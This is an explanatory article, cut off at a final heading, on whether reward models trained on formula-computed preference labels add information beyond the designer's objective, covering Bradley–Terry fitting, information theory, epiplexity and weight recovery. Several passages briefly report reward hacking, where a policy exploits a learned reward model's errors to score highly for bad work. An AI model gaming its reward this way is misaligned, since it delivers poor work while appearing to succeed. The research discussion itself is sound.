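# Do preference models trained on synthetic labels add information beyond the designer's objective?

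## How is a preference model trained on labels computed from a formula?

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a statistical model that gives every option a score. Developers fit it to comparisons in which someone picks the better of two answers, programs or car journeys, adjusting the model until the picked options tend to score higher. The scores then guide the training of another system, such as a chatbot or a robot.

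Often, though, a program does the picking instead of a person. A designer writes a formula that scores each option, usually a weighted sum of several things a computer can measure, and the program picks the option with the higher score. These picks are called synthetic labels. The procedure seems roundabout, because the designer starts with scores, keeps only the picks, and then fits a model to them to get scores back. It isn't obvious what the model could add that the formula didn't already have.

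The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The policy is the system being trained, which takes in a situation and outputs an action. The reward is a number attached to what happens, and training pushes the policy toward behaviour with a high total reward.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled earlier work on learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks. Their system runs three processes at the same time. A policy acts, for instance by playing an Atari game, and trains on a neural network's scores as its reward. A human compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. Supervised learning fits the network to the comparisons collected so far. They also ran a version in which a synthetic oracle replaced the human and immediately chose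 whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. The rest of the system stayed the same.

### Several objectives, one number

Take a delivery vehicle whose trips each get a mark from 0 to 1 on safety, speed and energy saving. The designer combines the marks:

f = 0.5 × safety + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × energy saving

Turning several objectives into one number is called scalarisation, and the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the weights. The formula f is the designer's objective. What the people concerned actually want from the vehicle, whether or not anyone has written it down, is the intended objective, R\*. Here are four trips:

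| Trip | Safety | Speed | Energy saving | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

B scores slightly higher than A because of a small difference in energy. B's safety is 0.3 lower, which lowers its score by 0.15, but its advantage in speed adds exactly 0.15 back.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses a similar set-up. One of its tasks puts a simulated car on a three-lane highway with three objectives: speed as a fraction of the permitted range, a point for keeping to the rightmost lane, and a penalty of −1 for a collision. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. To compare two short stretches of driving, a "scripted teacher" adds up each objective over each stretch, takes the weighted sum, and returns the stretch with the higher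 total, or a tie. Unlike the model in the delivery vehicle example, this one produces a separate score for each objective and receives the weights as an input, so it doesn't have to infer them.

Trips C and D show a weakness of weighted sums. C is dangerous but still beats D, because full marks on speed and energy make up for the missing safety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by adding up weighted logarithms. Their formula covers collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision, comfort and resemblance to human driving. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so good progress can't make up for a collision. Progress, time to collision and comfort still trade off against each other, because the formula averages them before taking the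 logarithm. If we use logarithms for the delivery vehicle and keep the same weights, C gets about −0.80 and D about −0.69, so two reasonable formulas produce opposite labels for the same pair.

### From scores to labels, and back to scores

The simplest labelling rule is to always prefer the option with the higher score, which makes the labels noiseless. B scores 0.02 higher than A, so the label is B, and it would also be B if the difference were 0.5.

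Noisy labels favour the higher score only with some probability, which grows with the difference. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(score of B − score of A), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving one half. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A multiplier on the difference sets how noisy the labels are. With a multiplier of 10, trip B's lead of 0.02 becomes 0.2, and σ(0.2) is about 0.55. The labeller then picks B in roughly 55 of 100 repetitions, and that frequency gives some information about the size of the gap, which a single noiseless label does not. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from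 preferences, calls the multiplier a rationality constant. At zero the labeller chooses at random, and as the multiplier grows without limit the labels become noiseless.

The formula's scale has no natural value, so the experimenter has to choose one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) rescales its formula until the average preference probability is 0.9.

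Fitting the model uses the same equation in the other direction. Now the scores belong to the learned preference model, r̂, and the procedure searches for scores that make the observed labels probable. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [ y log P(B preferred to A) + (1 − y) log P(A preferred to B) ]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and y is 1 if the label favours B, 0 if it favours A and ½ for a tie. An untrained model that scores both trips equally gives B a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on this pair. If the label is B, raising the probability to 0.55 lowers the loss to 0.60. If the label is A, the same change raises the loss to 0.80. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that minimising this loss is just logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

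The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. Noiseless labels are also a problem, because Bradley–Terry assumes noise. For these labels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a linear program to find a set of weights consistent with every label, though more than one set may be.

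The input to r̂ varies widely between systems. In the simplest case, r̂ receives the same three marks as f and has three weights to fit. Trips A and B then give the regression one row of data (the differences −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1) and one verdict. At the other extreme, r̂ is a large neural network that takes raw text or sensor readings as input and is never given the marks. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of this kind. Its formula is the share of a set of tests that a program passes when run, and its learned model scores the program from its text without running anything.

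In the last step, developers train the policy on r̂. They can instead use best-of-N sampling, where they generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest r̂ score.

### Why let a formula do the judging?

The obvious reason to compute labels from a formula is to save human time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a single experiment used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The scripted teacher of Mu and colleagues compares 300 pairs under ten different weightings each time the algorithm asks for feedback, which produces 3,000 labels.

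Formulas also let an experimenter repeat a run exactly and change one thing. Lee and colleagues built artificial labellers that each have a single flaw, which nobody could arrange with human labellers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, as a forgetful viewer might. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or call two clips equal when they are nearly tied.

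The third reason, which matters most for research, is that the experimenter knows the true scores behind labels from f and can check r̂ against them. This is impossible with human labels, because a person's true scores can't be looked up. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, describe it as standard practice to generate preferences from a reward hidden from the learning algorithm, and to use that reward again only for evaluation.

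Lee and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier work had mostly tested algorithms with perfect labellers, whereas people make mistakes. The two leading algorithms they tried performed fairly well on correct labels but often poorly once some labels were wrong. Success with a noiseless formula is therefore weak evidence about how a method will perform with human raters.

All of this concerns testing, where f stands in for a person's wishes and the aim is to see whether the method can recover them. Nobody intends to deploy the result. The code may look the same in a finished system, but there f replaces human judgement, and anything it omits will be missing unless something else supplies it.

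The clearest examples in real use come from programming. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write around 20 tests for each of many coding problems and used a stronger model to remove bad tests. This produced about 300,000 preference pairs without human labellers. In each pair, the winning program had to pass more than 80% of its tests and lead by more than 40 percentage points. The losing program had to pass at least one test, since a score of zero often meant a trivial syntax error. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead preferred any program that passed every test to any program that failed one, and found that this gave better results than the threshold rule.

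Research on driving policies also uses labels computed from formulas. Chen and colleagues sort candidate trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones by score. *DriveDPO* (2025) builds pairs in which the losing trajectory is close to what a human driver did but has a rule-based score below a threshold. Both methods train the driving policy on the labels without first fitting a preference model.

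"Synthetic label" also commonly means a label from a language model, which many developers ask to choose the better of two answers. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model relabelled 155,577 human comparisons of chatbot answers and agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Unlike labels computed from f, a language model's labels can carry information that no designer put into a formula, because the model was trained on a great deal of human writing. In their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use formula labels to check their method against a known answer. For the version they consider ready to deploy, they use labels from a language model working from a written specification.

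### Three yardsticks

Whether a learned model is any good depends on what one compares it with, and papers in this area use at least three standards.

Agreement with f means that r̂ ranks options as the formula does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure it by ranking 500 trajectories under both r̂ and f and computing Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when the rankings match on every pair and −1 when one reverses the other. Agreement with R\*, the intended objective, means that r̂ ranks options as the people concerned would. In a laboratory test, the experimenter stipulates that f and R\* are the same, so the two standards are identical. In a finished system they can differ, and only agreement with f is easy to compute.

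Policy quality measures how well the trained system behaves. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward earned by a policy trained on r̂ by the reward earned by a policy trained directly on the true reward. A ratio of 1 means the two policies earn the same true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer the ranking measure, partly because training policies takes a lot of computation and partly because the ranking measure covers all trajectories and not only the best ones. But covering all trajectories can also be a drawback, because training pushes a policy toward the top of the ranking, where one mistake can do more damage than many mistakes in the middle.

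Trips C and D show that r̂ can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose r̂ reproduces f perfectly and so ranks the dangerous trip C above D. If the people who live along the route would clearly prefer D, r̂ is wrong about this pair by the standard of R\*. The policy might still drive acceptably if traffic on the real route never lets a vehicle go fast enough to produce a trip like C.

### A redundant copy, or a contribution?

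One view is that a model trained on labels from f can at best reproduce f. Swamy and colleagues make a general version of this argument that also covers human labels. They cite the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that passing data through a reward model can lose information but not create it. The model may also reproduce f inaccurately. *Think2SQL* (2025), on training language models to write database queries, argues on practical grounds for using the rule directly. Learned reward models pick up accidental patterns, and a policy can exploit their errors to earn high scores for bad work (reward hacking).

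Zeng and colleagues trained the same starting models once on r̂ and once on the test results themselves. Starting from a base model without instruction training, training on the test results gave an average benchmark score of 52.3, against 49.1 for r̂. They suspect reward hacking explains the gap. Starting from two instruction-trained models, the gaps were under a point, with r̂ ahead for one model and the test results ahead for the other.

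The opposing view is that a learned model is useful because a correct formula can still be a poor training signal. *Think2SQL* concedes that a rule may return zero for almost everything a policy tries, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Zhu and colleagues report that policies trained on their learned model beat policies trained on the tests by 1.55 points for a smaller language model and 4.23 for a larger one. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for a learned model on simulated robots, using 1,400 synthetic labels. Mu and colleagues found that their method outperformed training on the true reward in the highway task, even though performance was measured by the true reward.

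Zhu and colleagues also added a syntax check and reshaped the scores, so their gain isn't due to the learned model alone. In the same experiments, two earlier reward models, including the one from Zeng and colleagues, did worse than the tests. Mu and colleagues report an advantage in a highway task and an energy-storage task, but on three standard benchmarks their method roughly tied with the true reward, except on one measure in one task, where it fell behind.

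The two views conflict less than they seem to. The argument from information theory concerns what information r̂ can contain, and the experimental gains concern how well a policy learns from it. A copy that adds no information could still be easier to learn from, as lecture notes can be easier to learn from than a textbook. Swamy and colleagues grant the loss of information and try to explain why the two-stage route so often works better anyway. The dispute is over a stronger claim, that r̂ can end up closer to R\* than f is. Policies that score better on f don't show this, and if r̂ does end up closer, the extra information must come from somewhere other than the labels.

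## Can such a model know more about what people want than the formula does?

Labels computed from a formula can't contain more information about what people want than the formula does. The standard measure for making this claim exact is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one uncertain thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Two unrelated things have zero bits of mutual information.

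Suppose the residents along the delivery route care most about either safety or speed, and an outsider considers the two equally likely. Call their wishes H. The designer talks to a few residents, then writes a formula that favors safety or speed, and picks the right one 90% of the time. Seeing the formula reduces the outsider's uncertainty about H from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the formula provides 0.53 bits of information about H.

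A program then labels pairs of trips with f, and training produces r̂. If the labels are few and noisy, r̂ may agree with f on only nine pairs in ten. It matches the residents' wishes when f matches them and r̂ agrees with f, or when f gets them wrong and r̂ disagrees with f. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so r̂ and H share 0.32 bits. Better training could raise this to at most 0.53 bits.

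The general result is the data processing inequality. It applies when influence runs along a chain in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor:

H → f → labels → r̂

I(H; r̂) ≤ I(H; labels) ≤ I(H; f)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof for training in general. In the notation used here, it counts what f and r̂ jointly reveal about H, in two different orders:

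I(H; f) + I(H; r̂ | f) = I(H; r̂) + I(H; f | r̂)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". I(H; r̂ | f) is zero because r̂ came only from f's labels, so someone who has f learns nothing more about the residents from r̂. I(H; f | r̂) is the information that training lost, 0.21 bits in the example, and it can't be negative. So I(H; r̂) can't exceed I(H; f).

Training also involves randomness, such as in the network's starting values and the order of the examples. Li and colleagues point out that this randomness adds no information, because it is unrelated to what one wants to know. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to the policy, which can't create information by generating more answers.

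### The formula has to be a choice

Mutual information only makes sense between things that could have turned out differently. If we treat f as fixed, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then I(H; f) is zero because a constant doesn't vary with anything, and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0, even if those weights match the residents' wishes perfectly. To get a meaningful statement, we have to assume the designer might have written a different formula if people had wanted something different.

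Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, model the designer in this way. They treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and assume that

P(designer writes f, given the true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour f produces in the training environment)

The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0, the designer is equally likely to write any formula, whatever people want, so f carries no information about their wishes. As β grows, the designer more reliably writes a formula that leads to good behaviour.

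The phrase "in the training environment" limits what can be learned from the formula. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which her formula leaves out. A formula with a heavy penalty for lava and one with no penalty would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so under the model Alice is equally likely to write either. Unless attitudes to lava correlate with attitudes to grass, her formula carries no information about lava, and neither does any model trained only on its labels, regardless of the size of the network or the number of pairs.

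Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless built a simulated robot that avoids the lava. It works out which true objectives are compatible with the formula and the training environment, finds that the value of lava could be almost anything, and plans cautiously. The robot hasn't learned whether Alice minds lava, but it still does better by her standards than a robot that takes the formula literally.

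The inequality limits how much information r̂ contains about R\*, but not how closely the two agree. A learned model could match people's rankings better than f does, through luck or because training happened to smooth out a mistake, without containing any more information about what they want. The fair comparison is with the best inference anyone could draw from f, which may be much better than f taken at face value.

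### Other routes into the model

Alice's robot had to know something besides the formula, namely the environment she had in mind. Let Z stand for everything other than f that shapes r̂ and might depend on what people want. The bound becomes

I(H; r̂) ≤ I(H; f, Z) = I(H; f) + I(H; Z | f)

The last term is what Z reveals to someone who already has f. If it is zero, the original bound returns.

Li and colleagues call a training process "information-open" when the corresponding term in their version is above zero. They use this distinction to explain why language models sometimes improve when trained on generated data and sometimes deteriorate. The processes that improve them include an outside signal, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a fixed rubric. This doesn't show that a preference model can contain more information about people's wishes than its formula does, because when a test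 suite produces the labels, the test suite is f. A language model may learn a great deal from the tests, but r̂ still has no more information about people's wishes than the tests do, unless some comes from another source.

Z obviously includes pretraining on human writing, but it also includes the choice of pairs, which is easier to overlook. Suppose f labels every pair, but the residents decide which trips to compare and pick only trips that pass the school. If r̂ is too simple to reproduce f everywhere, it will fit f best near the school. Someone who mapped where r̂ is accurate could then infer that the residents worry about the school, even if f contains nothing about it. The residents' judgement enters through their choice of pairs. The selection of pairs in *DriveDPO* also brings in human behaviour, because the losing trajectories resemble human driving. Pairs drawn at random from a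 simulator don't bring in human judgement or behaviour if nobody's wishes affected the simulator.

A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one whose choices look most sensible also adds to Z, after the labels have been made. So the strict chain from H through f to r̂ is easy to break in practice. But the wider bound is only an upper limit, because Z may contain plenty of information about people's wishes that never reaches r̂, or that reaches it in a form that doesn't improve its rankings. In the school example, an observer learns something about the residents from r̂, yet r̂ may still score a dangerous trip past the school too highly.

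If a developer uses one trained model to label the data for the next and no new information comes in, each round adds a link to the chain, and information about the original wishes can only stay the same or fall. Li and colleagues describe an example from their own work, a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements. In one version, it had to guess the requirements from the conversation, and each round of training used its verdicts from the previous round. The answers stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly all of them. The inequality explains why such a loop can't correct itself, but it doesn't explain why this judge became stricter, since the same reasoning would fit a judge that drifted toward accepting everything.

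### Information that is there but out of reach

Mutual information measures what someone with unlimited computing power could learn from a message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they look like noise to anyone else.

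Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

I_V(X → Y) = (lowest average loss when predicting Y without X) − (lowest average loss when predicting Y with X)

Each loss comes from the best predictor in V. The loss on a single prediction is −log₂ of the probability that predictor gave to the actual outcome. When V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to mutual information.

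Data can contain information that a given set of predictors can't use. Suppose a trip record contains two facts: whether the vehicle kept to the left, and whether the country drives on the left. All four combinations are equally common, and the trip is legal when the two facts match. Together the facts determine legality, so they carry one bit of information about it. Now let V contain only predictors that take a weighted sum of the two facts and pass it through the logistic function. No choice of weights does better than a coin toss, so the usable information is zero. If a program first replaces the two facts with one, "same side" or "different side", the usable information rises to one bit.

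The program created no mutual information, but it made the existing information usable. For usable information, the data processing inequality fails.

A preference model can't contain more information about H than the formula does, since I(H; r̂) ≤ I(H; f). But it can provide more usable information, because I_V(r̂ → H) can be larger than I_V(f → H). If f is a program thousands of lines long, someone with only an afternoon may learn more about what its designer wanted from r̂'s rankings than from reading the code.

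### What computation can add

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the argument further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, starting from what they call an apparent paradox. In standard information theory, a deterministic transformation can't increase information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2018, learned to play chess at a superhuman level without human games. It started from the rules and a training algorithm, both short to write down, and ended up with megabytes of learned weights. Finzi and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from assuming an observer with unlimited computation, for whom the rules of chess already settle every question of strategy.

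Their alternative measure, epiplexity, starts with all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data within a time limit T. From these it selects the program that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's probabilities

The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The other term, time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("each side is equally likely") does as well as any. A string that repeats 01 is low in both.

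Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the program length from the training run. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss falls quickly and then stops, because the network had little to learn, or if the loss never falls, because the network could not learn anything.

They tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The networks received a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers then estimated time-bounded entropy and epiplexity for a test set of 100 million tokens. Under rule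 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks soon predicted the outcome perfectly, and both measures were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling as the networks received more computation, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn.

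Another experiment with rule 54 suggests what the networks were learning. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. Given enough computation, the networks that wrote out every fourth row did better and their estimated program length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the rule itself. With less computation, the direct networks did better, and their estimated program length grew during training. Finzi and colleagues think these networks learned to recognise the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. A network with limited computation can thus hold more structure than the rule that produced its data, because it can't run the rule for enough steps.

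In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) applies the measure to markets and notes that if the learner receives a simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulator's output given that code can collapse. The designer of a preference model already has the rule, f, so a designer who can run f on every option of interest would gain little from r̂ on these grounds. The case for r̂ has to be that f takes a lot of compute to run or that its consequences are hard to find.

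### A formula too slow to run

Suppose the delivery company scores a route plan by running a traffic simulator 1,000 times, averaging the marks for safety, speed and energy saving, and applying the usual weights. The random seeds are fixed, so the same plan always gets the same score. Scoring one plan takes ten minutes. There are 10,000 possible plans every morning, so scoring them all would take 69 days on one machine.

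The company instead scores 2,000 old plans, which takes 100 machines a little over three hours, and fits r̂ to comparisons between them. The model takes the list of streets and the departure time as input, and scores all 10,000 new plans in a second. Suppose it ranks 90% of new pairs the same way f does.

r̂ adds no mutual information, because f and the two plans already determine which plan wins. But it can add usable information. Suppose V contains only rules that compare two numbers attached to the plans. A raw plan is a list of streets, so these rules have no numbers to compare and the usable information is zero. With r̂'s scores attached, a rule can give the higher-scoring plan a 90% chance of winning, and the usable information is 0.53 bits per pair. The company might also notice that r̂ gives low scores to plans that cross the market square before nine, because vans queue there and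 brake hard. This pattern follows from the weights and the simulator, though nobody wrote it into the formula, and the company couldn't see it until scoring plans took little computation.

The result depends on the choice of V. If V contained every program that runs within a second, r̂ would belong to V before anyone had trained it, and training would appear to add nothing. Finzi and colleagues raise this objection to Xu and colleagues' definition, which limits the time for using a predictor but not the time for finding one. Their own measure puts a single limit on both.

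But a more important limitation here is that epiplexity counts structure whether or not it is useful for a particular purpose, as Finzi and colleagues stress. They trained networks on chess games written with the final board either before or after the moves. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of a new task, the board-first networks were clearly better than the moves-first networks at judging which side had the better position, but only about as good at solving puzzles.

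The evidence is more mixed when the new task is further away. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained language models on 164 million tokens from automata whose rules were neural networks. This improved later performance on ordinary text by up to 6%, more than a first phase on 1.6 billion tokens of natural language did. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found instead that repeating natural text helped more than any of the synthetic data it tested, and that models gradually lost what the synthetic data had taught them once training on text began. Data generated by a rule may contain real structure that is of little use for tasks unrelated to the rule.

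The limit is stricter for people's wishes. Suppose the residents want quiet streets at night, but the simulator doesn't model noise, the designer never asked about it, and nobody considered it when selecting the old plans. Then the residents' feelings about noise had no effect on f or Z, so r̂ contains no information about them. It might still favour quiet streets because they happen to have less traffic, but it would favour them just as much if the residents didn't mind noise.

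Finzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in another experiment. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to the first five cells of the starting row from the network. To predict the result, the network had to work out what the hidden cells might have been, which the program generating the data never had to do. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, so the network learned structure that the generating program lacked. However, its loss levelled off at one bit per hidden cell. Reaching that level took exponentially more computation as the number of hidden cells grew, and neither larger networks nor more data lowered the loss further.

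The reply from bounded computation therefore refutes the claim that a model trained on f's labels must be useless to someone who has f. It gives no reason to expect such a model to capture a concern that neither f nor Z reflects. But r̂ can make the omission easier to find. If the company sees that r̂'s top-ranked plans send vans past bedroom windows at three in the morning, it can ask the residents about this, and their answer would be new information about H.

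## Does the trained model recover the designer's weights?

The data processing inequality limits what r̂ can contain, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets close to that limit. In the delivery example, three weights describe f completely: 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for energy saving. Someone who knows every trip's marks, but sees only which trip won each comparison, can usually work out these weights from noisy labels, given enough data. With noiseless labels, they can often get close, but they lose some information about how much better one trip is than another.

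### Noisy labels

Suppose r̂ takes the three marks as input and has one coefficient, c, for each. Fitting it is then a logistic regression on the differences between two trips' marks. For B against A, the model predicts

P(B preferred to A) = σ(−0.3 c_safety + 0.5 c_speed + 0.1 c_energy)

With a multiplier of 10, the labelling program picks B about 55% of the time. If it labels the pair often enough, an observer can measure that percentage accurately and convert it back into a difference between scores, ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2. Doing the same for A against C and for C against D gives three equations:

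−0.3 c_safety + 0.5 c_speed + 0.1 c_energy = 0.2

0.7 c_safety − 0.6 c_speed − 0.5 c_energy = 0.7

−0.7 c_safety + 0.7 c_speed + 0.75 c_energy = 0.1

The only solution is (5, 3, 2). The coefficients sum to 10, which is the multiplier, and dividing them by 10 gives the designer's weights.

This last step works only because the weights sum to 1 by convention. A designer with weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a multiplier of 1 would produce the same labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this holds in general, because the probability of a label depends only on the product of the multiplier and the difference in score.

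Real datasets rarely repeat a pair many times, but logistic regression can combine single labels on many different pairs. With 1,000 random pairs of trips whose marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimated safety coefficient would typically differ from 5 by about 0.3. Four times as many labels would halve the error.

### Noiseless labels

A noiseless label gives an inequality instead of an equation. "B over A" means that

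0.3 w_safety < 0.5 w_speed + 0.1 w_energy

This excludes the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for which the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.11. It permits about 72% of all the ways to divide a total weight of 1 among the three objectives, including (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

The label "A over C" requires 0.7 w_safety to exceed 0.6 w_speed + 0.5 w_energy. That rules out (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and leaves about 6% of the possible weightings. Adding "C over D" leaves about 3%. The other three comparisons among the four trips rule out no more, because they follow from the ranking B, A, C, D.

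In the remaining sets of weights, safety lies between 0.43 and 0.51, but speed ranges from 0.18 to 0.54 and energy saving from 0 to 0.39. A designer with weights of (0.48, 0.45, 0.07), who hardly cares about energy, would have labelled these trips the same way.

The remedy is to compare equally safe trips that trade speed against energy saving. Suppose one trip is 0.5 better on speed and 0.7 worse on energy saving than another. It scores 0.01 higher under f, so the speed weight must be more than 1.4 times the energy weight. If it is instead 0.8 worse on energy saving, it scores 0.01 lower, so the speed weight must be less than 1.6 times the energy weight. With these two labels added, the speed weight lies between 0.29 and 0.34 and the energy weight between 0.19 and 0.23.

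With sufficiently varied trips, one can estimate the ratios between the weights as precisely as one likes. Labels of "equal" are especially useful because each gives an exact equation. But no number of noiseless labels will determine the scale of f. In ordinary logistic regression on such labels, the coefficients grow without limit, because doubling them all makes every correct label more probable. Their final size depends on when training stops or how strongly the procedure penalises large coefficients.

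### Why noise helps

A flexible model can lose more than the scale. Suppose r̂ is a network that computes f³. It ranks every pair of trips as f does, so it fits every noiseless label perfectly. It also has the right trade-offs, since its score at any given trip rises with safety, speed and energy saving in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. But it gets the distances between trips wrong. Suppose one plan has equal chances of producing a trip that scores 0.9 or 0.3 under f, and another always produces a trip that scores 0.65. The gamble averages 0.60 under f, so the safe plan scores higher. Under r̂, the gamble averages 0.38 and the safe plan 0.27, so the gamble scores higher.

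Noisy Bradley–Terry labels would reveal the mistake, because their frequencies depend on the distances. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show exactly what unlimited comparisons leave undetermined. In their setting, each step has a reward, and labels compare trajectories, which are sequences of steps. If the multiplier is known and the noisy labels cover all pairs of trajectory fragments, they determine the reward of every step that can occur.

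Labels that cover only complete trajectories from the usual starting points leave a further ambiguity. Without discounting, a reward function could add a point whenever the vehicle enters the market square and subtract one whenever it leaves, without changing the total for a trip that passes through. This ambiguity, called potential shaping, is harmless in a fixed environment because it does not change the best policy.

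Noiseless labels on fragments never determine the scale of the reward. What else they leave undetermined depends on the environment. In the worst case, they determine only how the single-step rewards rank and which of them are zero. Noisy labels are therefore strictly more informative in the limit. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the cardinal information in the noise, but warn that the result relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

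Label noise helps recover the designer's weights only if the error rate depends on how much better one option is than the other. *B-Pref* includes an artificial labeller that errs 10% of the time, as often on close calls as on obvious ones. Repeating its comparisons would eventually show which option is better, but not by how much.

Noise also increases the number of labels needed. One noiseless label is enough to tell whether f ranks B above A, but an observer needs around 400 noisy ones to be reasonably sure. Xing shows that the required number is proportional to 1/(multiplier × gap)², so halving the multiplier quadruples it.

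A designer can avoid this trade-off, since the program already has the scores. The program could label gambles instead of single trips, because Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between probability distributions over trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and the harmless ambiguities. More simply, it could record the score gap along with the winner. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains models on comparisons ranked by strength, using signals such as how quickly a person answered. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data.

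Other methods deliberately discard the sizes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) train a model to agree with as many labels as possible. They prove that with the limiting form of their loss and noise-free labels, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that reproduce every label, so f³ would be as good as f. They also prove that moderate label noise leaves the best solution unchanged. This protects the model against labelling mistakes, but it also means the loss does not use the information about distance that Bradley–Terry noise would provide.

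### Unlimited labels can still be insufficient

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) count a reward function as recovered if it has the same best policies as the true one, which is a weaker requirement than matching the original weights. They prove that labels based on a segment's total reward can fail to meet even this requirement in three situations.

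One case is when the labels are noiseless. In their example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky action has equal chances of earning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, it would be worth −0.5, and the safe action would be better. But noiseless labels always rank the prize above zero and zero above the loss, so they are the same whether the weights are (−10, 0, 11) or (−10, 0, 9). The trips in the delivery example were varied enough to include near-ties, but here there are only three outcomes, and no two are nearly tied.

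When all the compared segments have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step also leaves the labels unchanged, with or without noise, because it changes both totals equally. But if an episode can end early, the constant can change the policy completely. A robot that loses a point per step will hurry to its goal, while one that gains a point per step will avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues report that models trained this way performed catastrophically in their grid worlds until the researchers added a fix. Skalse and colleagues get a more favourable result because they allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, for which the constant doesn't cancel.

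When each segment is a single step, the labels contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Different discount factors can lead to different best policies.

Knox and colleagues propose basing labels on regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They prove that such labels identify the best policies even without noise. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, learning from regret labels produced near-optimal policies more often than learning from total reward, at every dataset size. But to compute regret, a designer must already know how to behave optimally under f, which is usually what the training is meant to find out.

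### When Bradley–Terry is the wrong model

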